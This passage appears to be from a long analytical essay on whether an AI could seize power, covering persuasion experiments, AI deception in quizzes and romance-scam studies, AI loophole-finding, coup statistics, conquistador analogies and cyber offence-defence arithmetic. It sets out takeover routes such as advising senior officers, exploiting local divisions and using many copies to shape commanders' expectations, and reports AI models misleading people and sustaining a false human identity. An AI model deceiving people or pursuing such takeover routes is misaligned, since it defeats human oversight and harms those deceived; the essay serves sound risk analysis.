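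The AI won mostly by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 and only tied with the coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much the partner had made up.

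Arguably, such an AI has more stamina than a human debater rather than a deeper understanding of people. The allowance for human impatience applies here. But nobody could rely on a hostile AI to write slowly, so the distinction makes little practical difference where people are willing to read that much.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. One conversation would therefore be a poor way to build lasting public support for an AI, although repeated conversations might do better. A single conversation could still influence a decision the person was about to make.

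These results don't contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because participants give up nothing by changing a survey answer. But the results do weaken their reason for making it, which was that trained people were already close to the limit of persuasion. The AI shifted participants' political opinions roughly 1.5 times as far as elite debaters did.

### Actions with something at stake

Persuading people to act turned out to be different from changing their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to put their names and email addresses to real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. The AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with a neutral conversation.

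The first experiment tested 15 combinations of model and conversation type. Different combinations were best at increasing support for a petition and at getting people to sign it, and the correlation between the two effects was only 0.05. In the second experiment, supplying facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not already supported the cause, while signing rose mainly among those who had. The AI was getting sympathisers to act, which is much easier than getting people to act against their own interest.

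In one part of the contest with experts, each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any of it to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. When the researchers offered participants a new donation decision about four and a half months later, neither the canvassers' nor the AI's earlier conversations had a detectable effect.

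Narayanan and Kapoor had already explained why they would reject such a test, and the sum here was a twentieth of the one they criticised.

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants entered a lottery for a larger amount, £97, and decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some discussed it with another person, and some had no discussion. The final sample had 572 people, including the human advisers.

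Participants rated the AI as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but its advice had no significant effect on their decisions. They promised an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice.

This is weak evidence about persuasion, because nobody had told the AI to persuade. It mostly adapted to the person it was advising. When asked to make the decision itself, the model gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times, but the amounts it suggested in conversation averaged about £37. The result does show that people can trust an adviser without changing what they do with their money.

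Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind told their model to push people towards a particular choice. Their experiments had 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, and covered public policy, investment and health supplements. Some participants talked to Gemini 3 Pro, while others read cards that favoured one side. After talking to the AI, people were more likely to stake a small bonus on the investment plan they had just made. The stake could double, stay the same or halve, so staking the bonus was not obviously a mistake. In the policy and health experiments, the AI made no significant difference to what people did with their bonuses.

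Some versions of the model had instructions to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the policy conversations, these instructions raised the share of replies containing such tactics from 8.8 to 30.3 percent, but the model became no better at changing beliefs or behaviour. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change.

People in these experiments did not knowingly give up anything that mattered much to them, so Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about self-interest remains mostly untested. Researchers may never run the test the two want because, as Akbulut and colleagues point out, causing real harm to participants would be indefensible. The guard who would have to risk prison may well be as hard for an AI to persuade as for a human.

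### Getting help through deception

People also lose money unintentionally, and experiments can measure this on a small scale. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) gave 1,242 people roles in an online quiz. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, while human persuaders earned it for steering them towards an assigned answer, which was wrong about half the time. The researchers warned quiz takers that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

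When assigned a wrong answer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got quiz takers to choose it 46 percent of the time, while human persuaders managed 35 percent. People who took the quiz alone got about 30 percent of the questions wrong. Compared with that group, Claude's misleading advice raised the error rate by about 15 percentage points and the humans' advice raised it by about 8. The quiz takers acted against their financial interest only because they believed wrong answers, so the experiment is better evidence about deception than about persuading people to knowingly sacrifice their interests.

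Romance-baiting scams provide evidence from outside the laboratory. Fraudsters build an emotional relationship with a stranger by text message over weeks or months, then steer the victim into fake investments. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders, most of them trafficking survivors whom criminal gangs had forced to work on the scams. In one operation of about 300 people, 87 percent of the staff made first contact with victims and won their trust.

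All 34 insiders who were asked about AI from late 2024 onward reported using ChatGPT every day. They routinely used it to translate, polish and draft messages. Human specialists still took over to get the money, because gangs did not want a mistake to ruin weeks of work. Gangs had not fully automated the trust-building either, mainly because forced labour was still cheaper than paying for AI.

Gressel and colleagues then tested whether an AI could build the trust by itself. For a week, 22 volunteers chatted with two partners they believed were human, one of which was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with 46 percent of the volunteers (about 10 people) and the humans with 18 percent (4 people). The volunteers also trusted the AI more.

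The sample was tiny, and the human partners had only six hours of training, so experienced criminals might have done better. The AI also recommended a productivity app while the humans recommended a puzzle app, and some volunteers may have preferred the productivity app. The experiment is stronger evidence that an AI can maintain a false human identity, since it did so for a week, although some volunteers had moments of doubt.

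People can help an influence campaign without knowing who runs it. In 2020 Facebook removed accounts connected with Peace Data, a supposedly independent news site, and linked them to people from Russia's Internet Research Agency, which was known for online propaganda. The site had fake editors with AI-generated profile pictures, and it hired freelance journalists who apparently did not know who was behind it. In August 2024 OpenAI reported that it had banned ChatGPT accounts that an Iranian campaign had used to write articles and social media comments. Most of the campaign's social media posts attracted little or no attention.

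Like the clerk in the earlier example, Peace Data's freelancers could do an ordinary job without wanting to serve the campaign. However, people directed these campaigns and the romance scams, with AI as one of their tools. The cases show that an organisation with money, staff and a plausible front can get unwitting help, but not that an AI could set up or manage one without human accomplices.

### Many targets or one

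Romance scammers contact large numbers of strangers, quickly drop those who seem poor or sceptical, and spend their time on the rest. An AI that could hold thousands of conversations at once could do the same with less effort per person. If persuading any one of those people were enough, the AI could have a very low success rate and wouldn't need to be a brilliant persuader.

People vary a great deal in how easily they are persuaded, which favours this approach. In the quiz experiment, some people followed Claude's advice on every question, while others followed it only a tenth of the time. This variation also makes an average effect a poor guide to whether an AI could persuade a particular person, such as an officer whose support it needed. If that person were hard to persuade, finding someone easier to persuade wouldn't help.

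Getting anyone's attention is also difficult. The political conversations with expert persuaders and AI lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the participants were paid. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that across digital content, the number of people who see a message varies far more than how persuasive it is. They also expect platforms to tighten their identity checks as AI improves. Workplace deception can get attention more easily, because employees have to read messages that seem to come from their managers.

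Suspicion limits both approaches, but the quiz experiment suggests that it may not limit them very much. Claude's lead over human persuaders began at about 13 percentage points and shrank by about one point with each question. Liu and colleagues also looked at quiz takers who had remained at least 80 percent confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. After such an experience, they followed Claude's advice 60.5 percent of the time, down from 72.6 percent. There was no similar drop for human persuaders, whose advice people followed about 60 percent of the time before and after. Being caught therefore cost Claude its advantage over humans, but not its influence. (This analysis was exploratory, and the quiz had only ten questions.)

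Suspicion can also spread to honest people. Maier and colleagues truthfully told every participant whether they would be talking to a person or an AI, but only 64 percent of those with a human adviser believed it. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) cites a similar finding from the standards agency NIST that people distrust authentic content more when a label marks its origin as falsified or incomplete than when it has no label. An organisation that discovers a deception may therefore start doubting real instructions. Staff who confirm orders in person are harder to deceive, but they respond more slowly in an emergency.

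Fraudsters have so far kept operating despite exposure. Gressel and colleagues cite estimates that accounts linked to scams laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency in four years, and that fewer than 0.05 percent of the perpetrators are ever caught. Victims usually don't know each other, so when one discovers the fraud, the fraudster can drop that identity and start again with someone else. An AI that deceived several employees of the company running it would be in a weaker position, because the employees could compare what it had told them and the company could cut off the AI's access to all of them at once.

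## Exploiting weaknesses in institutions

Unlike fraud, using a loophole does not require deception. A taxpayer can tell the tax authority the whole truth and still pay less than the legislators intended.

In *The Coming AI Hackers*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier (2021) calls this a hack, which he defines as "something that a system allows, but that is unintended and unanticipated by its designers". By this definition, a hacker follows the rules while defeating their purpose, so hacking isn't cheating. For example, someone in ice hockey discovered that a stick with a curved blade made shots faster, more accurate and more dangerous. The rules didn't cover curved blades because nobody had thought of them.

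Schneier compares the tax code to a program that takes in a year's financial information and outputs the tax owed. Like any large program, it has bugs, but only some of them are vulnerabilities. A 2017 US tax law accidentally raised the tax on military death benefits, and some bereaved families received surprise bills of $10,000 or more. This bug was not a vulnerability, because nobody could use it to pay less tax.

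### One loophole from discovery to repair

The same law capped the deduction for state and local taxes, including property tax, at $10,000 a year. The president signed it on 22 December 2017, but the cap applied only from 2018, so homeowners began paying their 2018 property tax before New Year to avoid the cap.

Suppose a homeowner owes $16,000 in property tax every year and no other state or local taxes. Under the cap, $6,000 of the 2018 bill would no longer be deductible. By paying that bill in December 2017, the homeowner could hope to deduct all of it under the old rules and save $1,800 at a tax rate of 30 percent, without having to forecast anything beyond the end of the year.

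The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, closed most of the gap on 27 December, five days after the signing. It announced that prepaid property tax was deductible in 2017 only if the local authority had also assessed it that year, which ruled out most prepayments. Congress didn't have to vote, because the IRS was interpreting existing law. The ruling also applied to people who had already paid. A software patch, by contrast, stops later break-ins but doesn't recover what earlier intruders took.

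Repairs to the law usually take longer. Congress took two years to reverse a tax on military death benefits, an error that nobody defended. In 2021 Schneier wrote that this acknowledged mistake was still in force after almost four years, but Congress had reversed it in December 2019. Other loopholes have beneficiaries who want to keep them, and some arise from how several countries' laws interact. In the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", for example, technology companies used Irish and Dutch subsidiaries to shift profits to places with little or no tax.

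### Why law is harder to test than software

A hacker with a private copy of a program can test an exploit quickly, but a tax adviser with a new scheme may wait years for an audit, and longer for a judgment. The court may then decide that the rule means something other than its wording suggests, whereas a computer runs the program as written.

Schneier thinks vague rules contain more loopholes because they leave more room for interpretation. He also expected ambiguity to protect most institutions from AI in the near term, since an AI would need formal rules, a defined goal and feedback on its performance. Both claims can be true, because vagueness can create loopholes while making it hard to know which ones will work. Language models can now read statutes in ordinary English, which removes part of the obstacle, but they still lack feedback on their performance.

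For *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) collected 36 known American tax-avoidance strategies, most of them from the IRS's public registry, and spent at least nine hours of a tax expert's time on each. They also wrote a version of every strategy with one step changed so that it was bound to fail. Then they asked AI models which strategies were "viable". A viable strategy has enough legal basis that the taxpayer may escape penalties, even if it would lose in court.

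| Model | Real strategies judged viable | Broken strategies judged viable |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 35 of 36 | 12 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35 of 36 | 20 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |

A human expert would have rejected all the broken versions. The models tended to assume extra facts that would rescue them.

Suppose an AI as good as o3 invents 100 strategies, of which five are viable. At the rates in the table, it would approve about 5 viable strategies and 32 that aren't, so only 13 percent of the strategies it approved would be viable. An attacker exploiting software could run all 37 and keep whatever worked, but a taxpayer would have to use them on tax returns and wait to learn which ones worked.

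During these experiments an older model, o1-preview, produced a strategy that appeared new and workable. Three months later, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme judged it "probably a loser in court" in *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2025), and thought the taxpayer would probably have to report it to the IRS. They still regarded it as a warning about the danger to tax revenue. By late 2026 the best models were well ahead of all those tested, so the scores probably understate what AI can now do.

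A newer benchmark, SocioHack, gives the AI the feedback that real law lacks. Researchers rewarded a small model based on Alibaba's Qwen3 for scoring highly in simulated institutions. In one simulation, the model had to maximise revenue from deep-sea mining without violating the United Nations' Law of the Sea. A stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged whether the small model had exploited a loophole. The researchers then patched the loophole and repeated the cycle. Simanaitis (2026) quotes a report in *Science* that the small model rediscovered more than 60 percent of the real-world loopholes that lawmakers and regulators had since fixed.

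This is better evidence about how well a model can search for loopholes than about whether it could exploit them in real institutions. According to Neural Horizons' *The Loophole Machine*, the benchmark has 72 environments, and during training the model could see the rules, the current patches and the scoring rubric. Governments publish their rules and amendments, but they provide no rubric for immediately checking whether a scheme will survive in court. The model's training data may also have described some of the historical loopholes, so part of the 60 percent could come from memory. However, the model was small, and a stronger one might find more.

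Even loopholes that courts would eventually close can cause trouble if there are enough of them. In *Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity*, Schneier (2021) doubts that the IRS could deal with dozens of new loopholes at once, let alone thousands. *Can we rely on law*, a LessWrong post from July 2026, raises the same concern about speed but is optimistic overall that legal tools can keep up.

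*Legal Zero-Days* (2025) uses that name for unknown flaws in the law that could cause immediate and serious disruption if exploited. Its example is a clause in Australia's constitution that had barred dual citizens from parliament since 1901. In 2017 several members turned out to hold a second citizenship, often without having known it. The deputy prime minister lost his seat, and the government's majority was in danger. But he gave up his other citizenship and won the seat back at a by-election within weeks. Someone who finds such a flaw can disrupt a government without gaining any power over it.

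### How often coups succeed

Coups are a better test of whether anyone can seize a state without forecasting far ahead, because plotters mainly have to predict what a limited number of people will do over the next few days.

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive. An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The paper counts 457 attempts in 94 countries, of which 227 (49.7 percent) succeeded. *Coups and Regimes* reports 491 attempts and 245 successes in an updated version of the data. Success rates vary widely between countries. Plotters succeeded in 9 of 13 attempts in Haiti and in none of 13 in Venezuela.

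*Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) compares six datasets of coups, with overall success rates between 40 and 51 percent. Its own dataset counts a coup as successful only if the plotters hold power for ten days. In that dataset, coups led by officers who already belonged to the political elite succeeded 76.4 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for those led by officers outside it, who were mostly of middle and lower rank.

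People have seized states about 245 times since 1950 on plans that took effect within days, so long-range forecasting can't be a general requirement for seizing power. But the success rates are less encouraging for an AI than they look, because the plotters were by definition already inside the state. Powell and Thyne also left out rumours and plots that never became open attempts, so someone who starts planning a coup has a less than 50 percent chance of success. And a coup counted as successful if the plotters held power for at least seven days, which is far short of lasting control.

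Plotters also can't usually try again, because failure can mean prison, exile or death. Coups therefore resemble the version of the ten-step plan in which any failed step ends the plan. If an AI needed five coups in five countries, each with an independent 50 percent chance of success, all five would succeed about 3 percent of the time. At the success rate of elite officers, the figure would be 26 percent.

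### Backing the likely winner

*Seizing Power*, by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, draws on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and on data about 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. Singh thinks a coup is a *coordination game*, which he defines by each person's "incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). Officers often can't tell whether a coup in progress will succeed, and choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous, as The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* points out. Older views treat a coup either as a battle won by the stronger or more skilful side, or as an election among officers won by the more popular side.

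A simple model, which is not Singh's own, shows why this might matter more than politics. Suppose an officer thinks the coup has a probability p of succeeding. Backing the winner is worth B, and backing the loser costs L. Let v be how much the officer likes the plotters' cause, with a negative value for someone who dislikes it. The officer does better by joining if

(2p − 1)(B + L) + v > 0

If B + L is 100 and v is −10, the officer joins once p exceeds 0.55. So an officer who mildly opposes the coup will still support it if it looks slightly more likely to succeed than to fail. Most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed said they had chosen the side more likely to win, out of self-interest and responsibility for their soldiers, according to the historian Danny Orbach's review, *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017).

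Plotters can exploit this by seizing the main broadcasting station and announcing that they have already won. If enough officers believe the announcement, they will support the coup and it will succeed. Generals have an advantage because other officers expect people to follow them, which fits the higher success rate of coups led by elite officers.

The stronger side can also lose because of false beliefs. In Singh's account of the 1991 Soviet coup, the plotters had more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters. But Yeltsin's side persuaded the public and the army that the plotters were feeble old men whose troops were deserting them. The plotters came to doubt that their soldiers would obey, called off the attack on parliament and lost.

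Coordination also makes coups hard to predict. Suppose the first of ten garrisons will rebel on its own, the second will join if one other has rebelled, the third if two others have, and so on. All ten will then rebel. But if the second commander is slightly more cautious and waits for two others, the coup stops at one garrison, although the other nine commanders are unchanged. To predict the outcome, a plotter would need to know how many others each commander would wait for, and the commanders may not know this themselves.

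Orbach accepts much of the theory but thinks Singh dismisses ideology and civilians too quickly. In July 1944, both the officers plotting against Hitler and their opponents assumed that German soldiers would not follow a coup while he was alive. When news came that he had survived the bomb, even some supporters of the plot deserted it. In Japan in 1936, junior officers occupied much of central Tokyo and seemed to be gaining support until the emperor, whose authority even the rebels regarded as divine, ordered the army to put them down. In the model, ideology can change p for everyone at once, as well as v for one officer.

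The 2016 coup attempt in Turkey raises a problem for the broadcasting strategy. The rebels took over a major television station, but President Erdoğan addressed the nation through an aide's phone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. Orbach concludes that plotters in a modern country can no longer silence the other side. He also objects that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and that the data exclude everything before 1950. These criticisms limit how far the theory generalises, but they don't show that plotters need long forecasts, because the Turkish plotters' mistake was about what would happen that same night.

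### The conquistadors

Coups use the state's own army, but participants in the 2014 reading group on *Superintelligence* wondered whether Cortés and Pizarro showed that a small outside group could seize power. Daniel Kokotajlo developed this into a longer argument for the research group AI Impacts in 2020 and added a third case.

- **Hernán Cortés** landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and 13 horses. He took the Aztec emperor hostage in his own palace, then defeated a Spanish force twice the size of his own that had come to arrest him, and absorbed its survivors. In the final assault on the capital in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies.
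- **Francisco Pizarro** arrived in the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. He captured the emperor at a meeting, gave orders through him, and later ruled through puppets.
- **Afonso de Albuquerque** usually had about 1,000 European soldiers. By 1513 he had captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, from opponents who sometimes had more cannons than he did.

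Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region with only modest advantages in technology and cunning, even if it knows little about the region and its members fight among themselves. Conquerors such as Cortés exploited local divisions and learned as they went. By analogy, an AI might be able to take over with only the sort of advantage that Cortés had over his opponents, without being stronger than the rest of the world combined.

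The three cases give mixed evidence in the dispute about forecasting. Cortés knew almost nothing about the Aztecs when he landed, so he can't have planned the campaign in detail. But Kokotajlo himself credits the conquerors with ambitious long-term plans that worked, and Afonso's took about seven years. Barak and Edelman could reply that AI would have little advantage in exactly this kind of strategic skill. However, Afonso's goal was simple, and he could judge his progress port by port, much as the company that sacrifices profit for growth can measure that growth.

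The most common objection is that disease was the main cause of these conquests. Smallpox killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, which helped start the civil war that Pizarro exploited. But Kokotajlo points out that in Mexico smallpox arrived after Cortés had seized the emperor, that it struck his allies as well as his enemies, and that he still had to fight a huge army for the capital. Smallpox played no part in Afonso's success. As a fallback, Kokotajlo argues that a modest advantage may be enough when a society is already in chaos.

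That is a large concession about the Inca case. An epidemic that kills half of an empire's population may reduce its power by much more than half, because the deaths can break the chain of command. The lesson would then be at least as much about catastrophes as about cunning. The objection is weaker against the Mexican case.

Spaniards made up roughly 1 percent of the army that took the Aztec capital, so one could equally describe the war as a victory of Mexican city-states over their overlord, with Spanish help. Kokotajlo attributes the alliance to Spanish diplomatic skill, which seems partly fair, since the Spaniards ended up ruling their former allies. But Cortés did not create the resentment of Aztec rule, and a newcomer to a more united country would have had less resentment to exploit.

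The conquerors also had some support from home. Kokotajlo stresses that Spain and Portugal sent only a small part of their strength, but also suggests that claiming to represent a powerful state may have been crucial in getting Cortés and Pizarro a hearing. Afonso had more support from home than either of them. World History Encyclopedia's *Francisco Pizarro* describes how Pizarro, after setbacks on earlier voyages, returned to Spain to seek royal approval for a larger expedition, so he was able to retreat to safety and try again.

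Finally, people remember successful expeditions more than failed ones. Kokotajlo answers that three such conquests from the same corner of Europe within a few decades are unlikely to be luck. He had also predicted a third example before he found Afonso, and he thinks the conquistadors had few failures. There were some serious ones, though. Pánfilo de Narváez, who commanded the force that Cortés defeated, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four are known to have returned. The conquests show that such takeovers are possible, but without a list of every expedition, nobody can calculate a success rate like the one for coups.

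One reader asked Kokotajlo why small but powerful organisations don't take over weak countries today, and suggested that leading nations might punish anyone who tried. If so, an AI that tried would also have to contend with countries it had not yet attacked.

### What carries over to an AI

An AI has no rank, citizenship or property, so it can't hold a military command, and the profit from a tax loophole goes to the person or company that files the return. Schneier expects AI hacking to reinforce existing power because the wealthy will own the systems and choose their targets. An AI with its own goals would have to rely on the legal standing of people, either by working through a company's staff or by advising someone who already has authority. The coup data suggest that it would do much better advising a senior officer than a junior one.

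Kokotajlo imagines something like this, a conflict of "humans vs. humans-with-AI-advisers" in which the side with AI wins and the advisers have "somehow" become the real rulers by the end. That "somehow" leaves the hardest step unexplained. A general who wins with an AI's help still commands the army afterwards, and can dismiss the adviser unless he has come to depend on it. Pizarro controlled the Inca emperor by holding him captive, which an AI couldn't do without loyal people or machines.

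An AI's main advantage over human plotters is that it could act in many places at once. Copies of one system could study the laws of every country, or talk to every garrison commander in the same hour. A human conspiracy has to recruit members one at a time, and any of them may betray it, whereas copies of an AI might trust each other more readily. If each commander mainly wants to know what the others will do, whoever talks to all of them has great influence over what each of them expects.

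However, commanders can share what they learn, just as deceived employees of one company can. Copies of the same system are likely to share weaknesses, so a defender who learned to recognise one copy might recognise them all. Legal schemes have a similar problem, since a single ruling can invalidate every tax return that used the same loophole.

Exploiting local divisions may be the conquistador tactic most applicable to AI takeover. The Tlaxcalans fought Cortés before becoming his most important allies. They did not have to trust the Spaniards to see them as useful against the Aztecs, a more familiar enemy. A government losing a war might make the same calculation about an AI, even after years of warnings.

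## Attackers, defenders and small capability gaps

Security specialists often say that an attacker has to succeed only once, while a defender has to succeed every time. If that were always true, an attacker only slightly better than the defenders would eventually get in, and a small capability gap might be enough for a takeover.

The saying fits an attacker who has many possible targets and doesn't mind which one it breaks into. If there are n independent targets and the attacker has a probability p of breaking into each, the chance of at least one breach is

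1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attacker who tries 100 targets, with an independent 1 percent chance of success at each, has a 63 percent chance of breaching at least one. Raising the chance at each target to 2 percent increases this to 87 percent. Trying 200 targets at 1 percent has almost the same effect, so an attacker can gain about as much from making more attempts as from becoming more skilled.

Inside a network, the same arithmetic favours the defender, who has to notice the intruder only once. Small chances of detection add up over many steps, as in the earlier example of a security team watching The Last Ones. If each step has a 5 percent chance of being detected, the defender catches 79 percent of 30-step intrusions.

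Suppose an attacker tries 30-step intrusions of this kind on 100 networks. If each owner acts alone, about 21 intrusions will succeed. But if the attacker tries the networks one at a time, and every owner blocks it after the first detection, it has only a 21 percent chance of completing even one. So whether the saying holds depends heavily on whether defenders share warnings and act on them.

### More effort on both sides

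A similar imbalance exists within a single program, as the security engineer Ross Anderson argued in 2001. The maker has to find every flaw, while an attacker needs only one that the maker missed.

Suppose a program has 1,000 equally well-hidden flaws, and its maker tests it ten times as much as an attacker does. By the time the attacker has found 1 flaw, the maker has found 10. The extra testing gives the maker very little protection, because it has found only 1 percent of the flaws and there is a 99 percent chance that the attacker's flaw isn't among them.

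Now suppose both sides increase their testing in proportion. Let d be the average number of times that the maker's testing would come across each flaw. If testing finds flaws at random, the maker misses a particular flaw with probability e^(−d), and the attacker finds it with probability 1 − e^(−d/10). The expected number of flaws that only the attacker knows is

1,000 × (1 − e^(−d/10)) × e^(−d)

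| Maker's testing (d) | Share of flaws the maker has found | Flaws only the attacker knows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 9 |
| 1 | 63% | 35 |
| 3 | 95% | 13 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.7 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.03 |

At first, more testing by both sides helps the attacker. Once the maker has found most of the flaws, further testing by both sides helps the maker, even though the attacker's share of the testing stays at a tenth.

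*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) summarises a general result by Garfinkel and Dafoe on how the offence–defence balance changes as both sides invest more. When total investment is low, increasing it tends to help attackers, because a flaw they find is probably one the defender has missed. When total investment is already high, increasing it tends to help defenders, because an unchanging system has a finite number of flaws and a defender who keeps looking can find nearly all of them.

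AI makes testing easier for everyone, so it should move software down the table. The best evidence on how far it has moved comes from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and had early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits more capable models and the developers' improved techniques for steering them and filtering the results.

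According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, the industry had quietly regarded eliminating exploits as unrealistic and tried only to make them very expensive. Mozilla now thinks defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

That may be right, but the number of fixes can't prove it, because a maker would also find hundreds of flaws in a month if thousands more remained. It would be more reassuring if equally intensive searches in later months found fewer and fewer serious flaws.

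Real programs also keep changing. Murphy and Stone point out that new features, changes by suppliers and even security fixes can introduce new flaws. If new flaws appear at a steady rate, the maker and the attacker keep competing to find each one first. An attacker with a tenth of the maker's effort will find about 1 flaw in 11 first. When both sides double their effort, that share stays the same, but the maker takes half as long to find the flaws the attacker found first, so the attacker has less time to use each one. Extra effort on both sides therefore still favours the defender here, provided that the fixes reach people's machines.

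### How much a small edge is worth

The race to find a flaw is a case of a simple formula for contests. If the attacker's skill is A and the defender's is D, the attacker wins with probability

P = Aᵐ / (Aᵐ + Dᵐ)

The exponent m measures how strongly the outcome depends on relative skill instead of luck. When m is 0, every contest is a coin toss. In the race for a flaw, m is 1 and each side's chance is proportional to its effort. The table gives the attacker's chance of winning for two sizes of advantage:

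| m | 10 percent more skilled | Twice as skilled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 67% |
| 10 | 72% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 99% | over 99.9% |

A small gap is therefore decisive in some contests and almost worthless in others.

Repetition can turn a contest with a low m into one with a higher m. Suppose a side with a 10 percent edge competes in many races, each with m = 1, and wins overall if it wins most of them. It wins a series of 101 races about 68 percent of the time and a series of 1,001 about 93 percent. These figures assume that the edge stays the same and that the loser, like the frozen copy of KataGo, never learns from its defeats.

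Anything that affects the outcome regardless of skill lowers m. If a company has left a well-known flaw open, a mediocre attacker will get in almost as often as a brilliant one. If the company has disconnected the machine from every network, both will probably fail. Skill matters most against targets between these extremes, where a good attacker can get in but an ordinary one can't.

Nobody seems to have measured m for hacking, and its value depends on how one measures skill. Suppose each doubling of computing power makes an AI 10 percent more skilled. A contest with an m of 10 when measured by skill would then have an m of only about 1.4 when the same contest is measured by computing power. So the formula can show why a small gap might or might not decide a contest, but it can't yet predict who would win.

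### A lead measured in months

Evaluators usually measure the gap between models as a time lag. In *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, published in October by the research group Epoch AI, Lee and Barry (2026) compared closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. They estimate that the best open-weight model for hacking, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

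In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British institute AISI estimates that two slightly older open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, are four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months for AI capabilities in general in early 2026, so open models may be further behind in hacking than in other work.

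Converting months into a ratio of skill requires a rate of progress. The research firm Lyptus Research estimates that the length of hacking task AI can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. If a model is L months behind and the doubling time is T months, the leader can complete tasks that are longer by a factor of

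2^(L/T)

With a lead of six to seven months, the leader can complete tasks 2.1 to 2.3 times as long as the follower can. With AISI's February 2026 estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time, that rises to 2.4 to 2.8 times. At either rate, a 10 percent edge in task length equals only about three weeks of progress.

If task length were the right measure of skill for the contest formula, the side with a six-to-seven-month lead would win 67 to 74 percent of contests at m = 1, and more than 99.9 percent at m = 10. So uncertainty about m matters much more than whether the lead is six months or seven.

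Spending more can also make up for a lag. When Lyptus raised the limit on GPT-5.3 Codex from two million tokens to ten million, the length of the tasks it could complete half the time rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. That 3.4-fold increase is larger than the benefit of a six-month lead. A defender with an older model and a large budget might keep up with an attacker who has a better model and a small budget, at least in work where more attempts help. But attackers can spend more too, so this helps defenders only if they have more money or computing power than the attackers.

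Against ordinary criminals, the lag gives defenders a head start. The companies with the best closed models can let software makers use them to find and fix flaws before criminals can download comparable models. Project Glasswing works this way, and Mozilla's fixes came from the same kind of access. OpenAI and Anthropic also require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

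Z.ai gave defenders much less time. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks, during which selected security partners could use the model. After that, anyone could use it. Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities, and it scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws. That put it ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it trailed both on a test of developing exploits. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* quotes AISI, which describes open weights as a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" because a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

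The software developer jyn argues in *a year to fix security* that the best models can find and fix the industry's flaws in the time left, and that the hard part is deploying the fixes. The evidence from 2026 mostly supports this.

### How fixes help attackers

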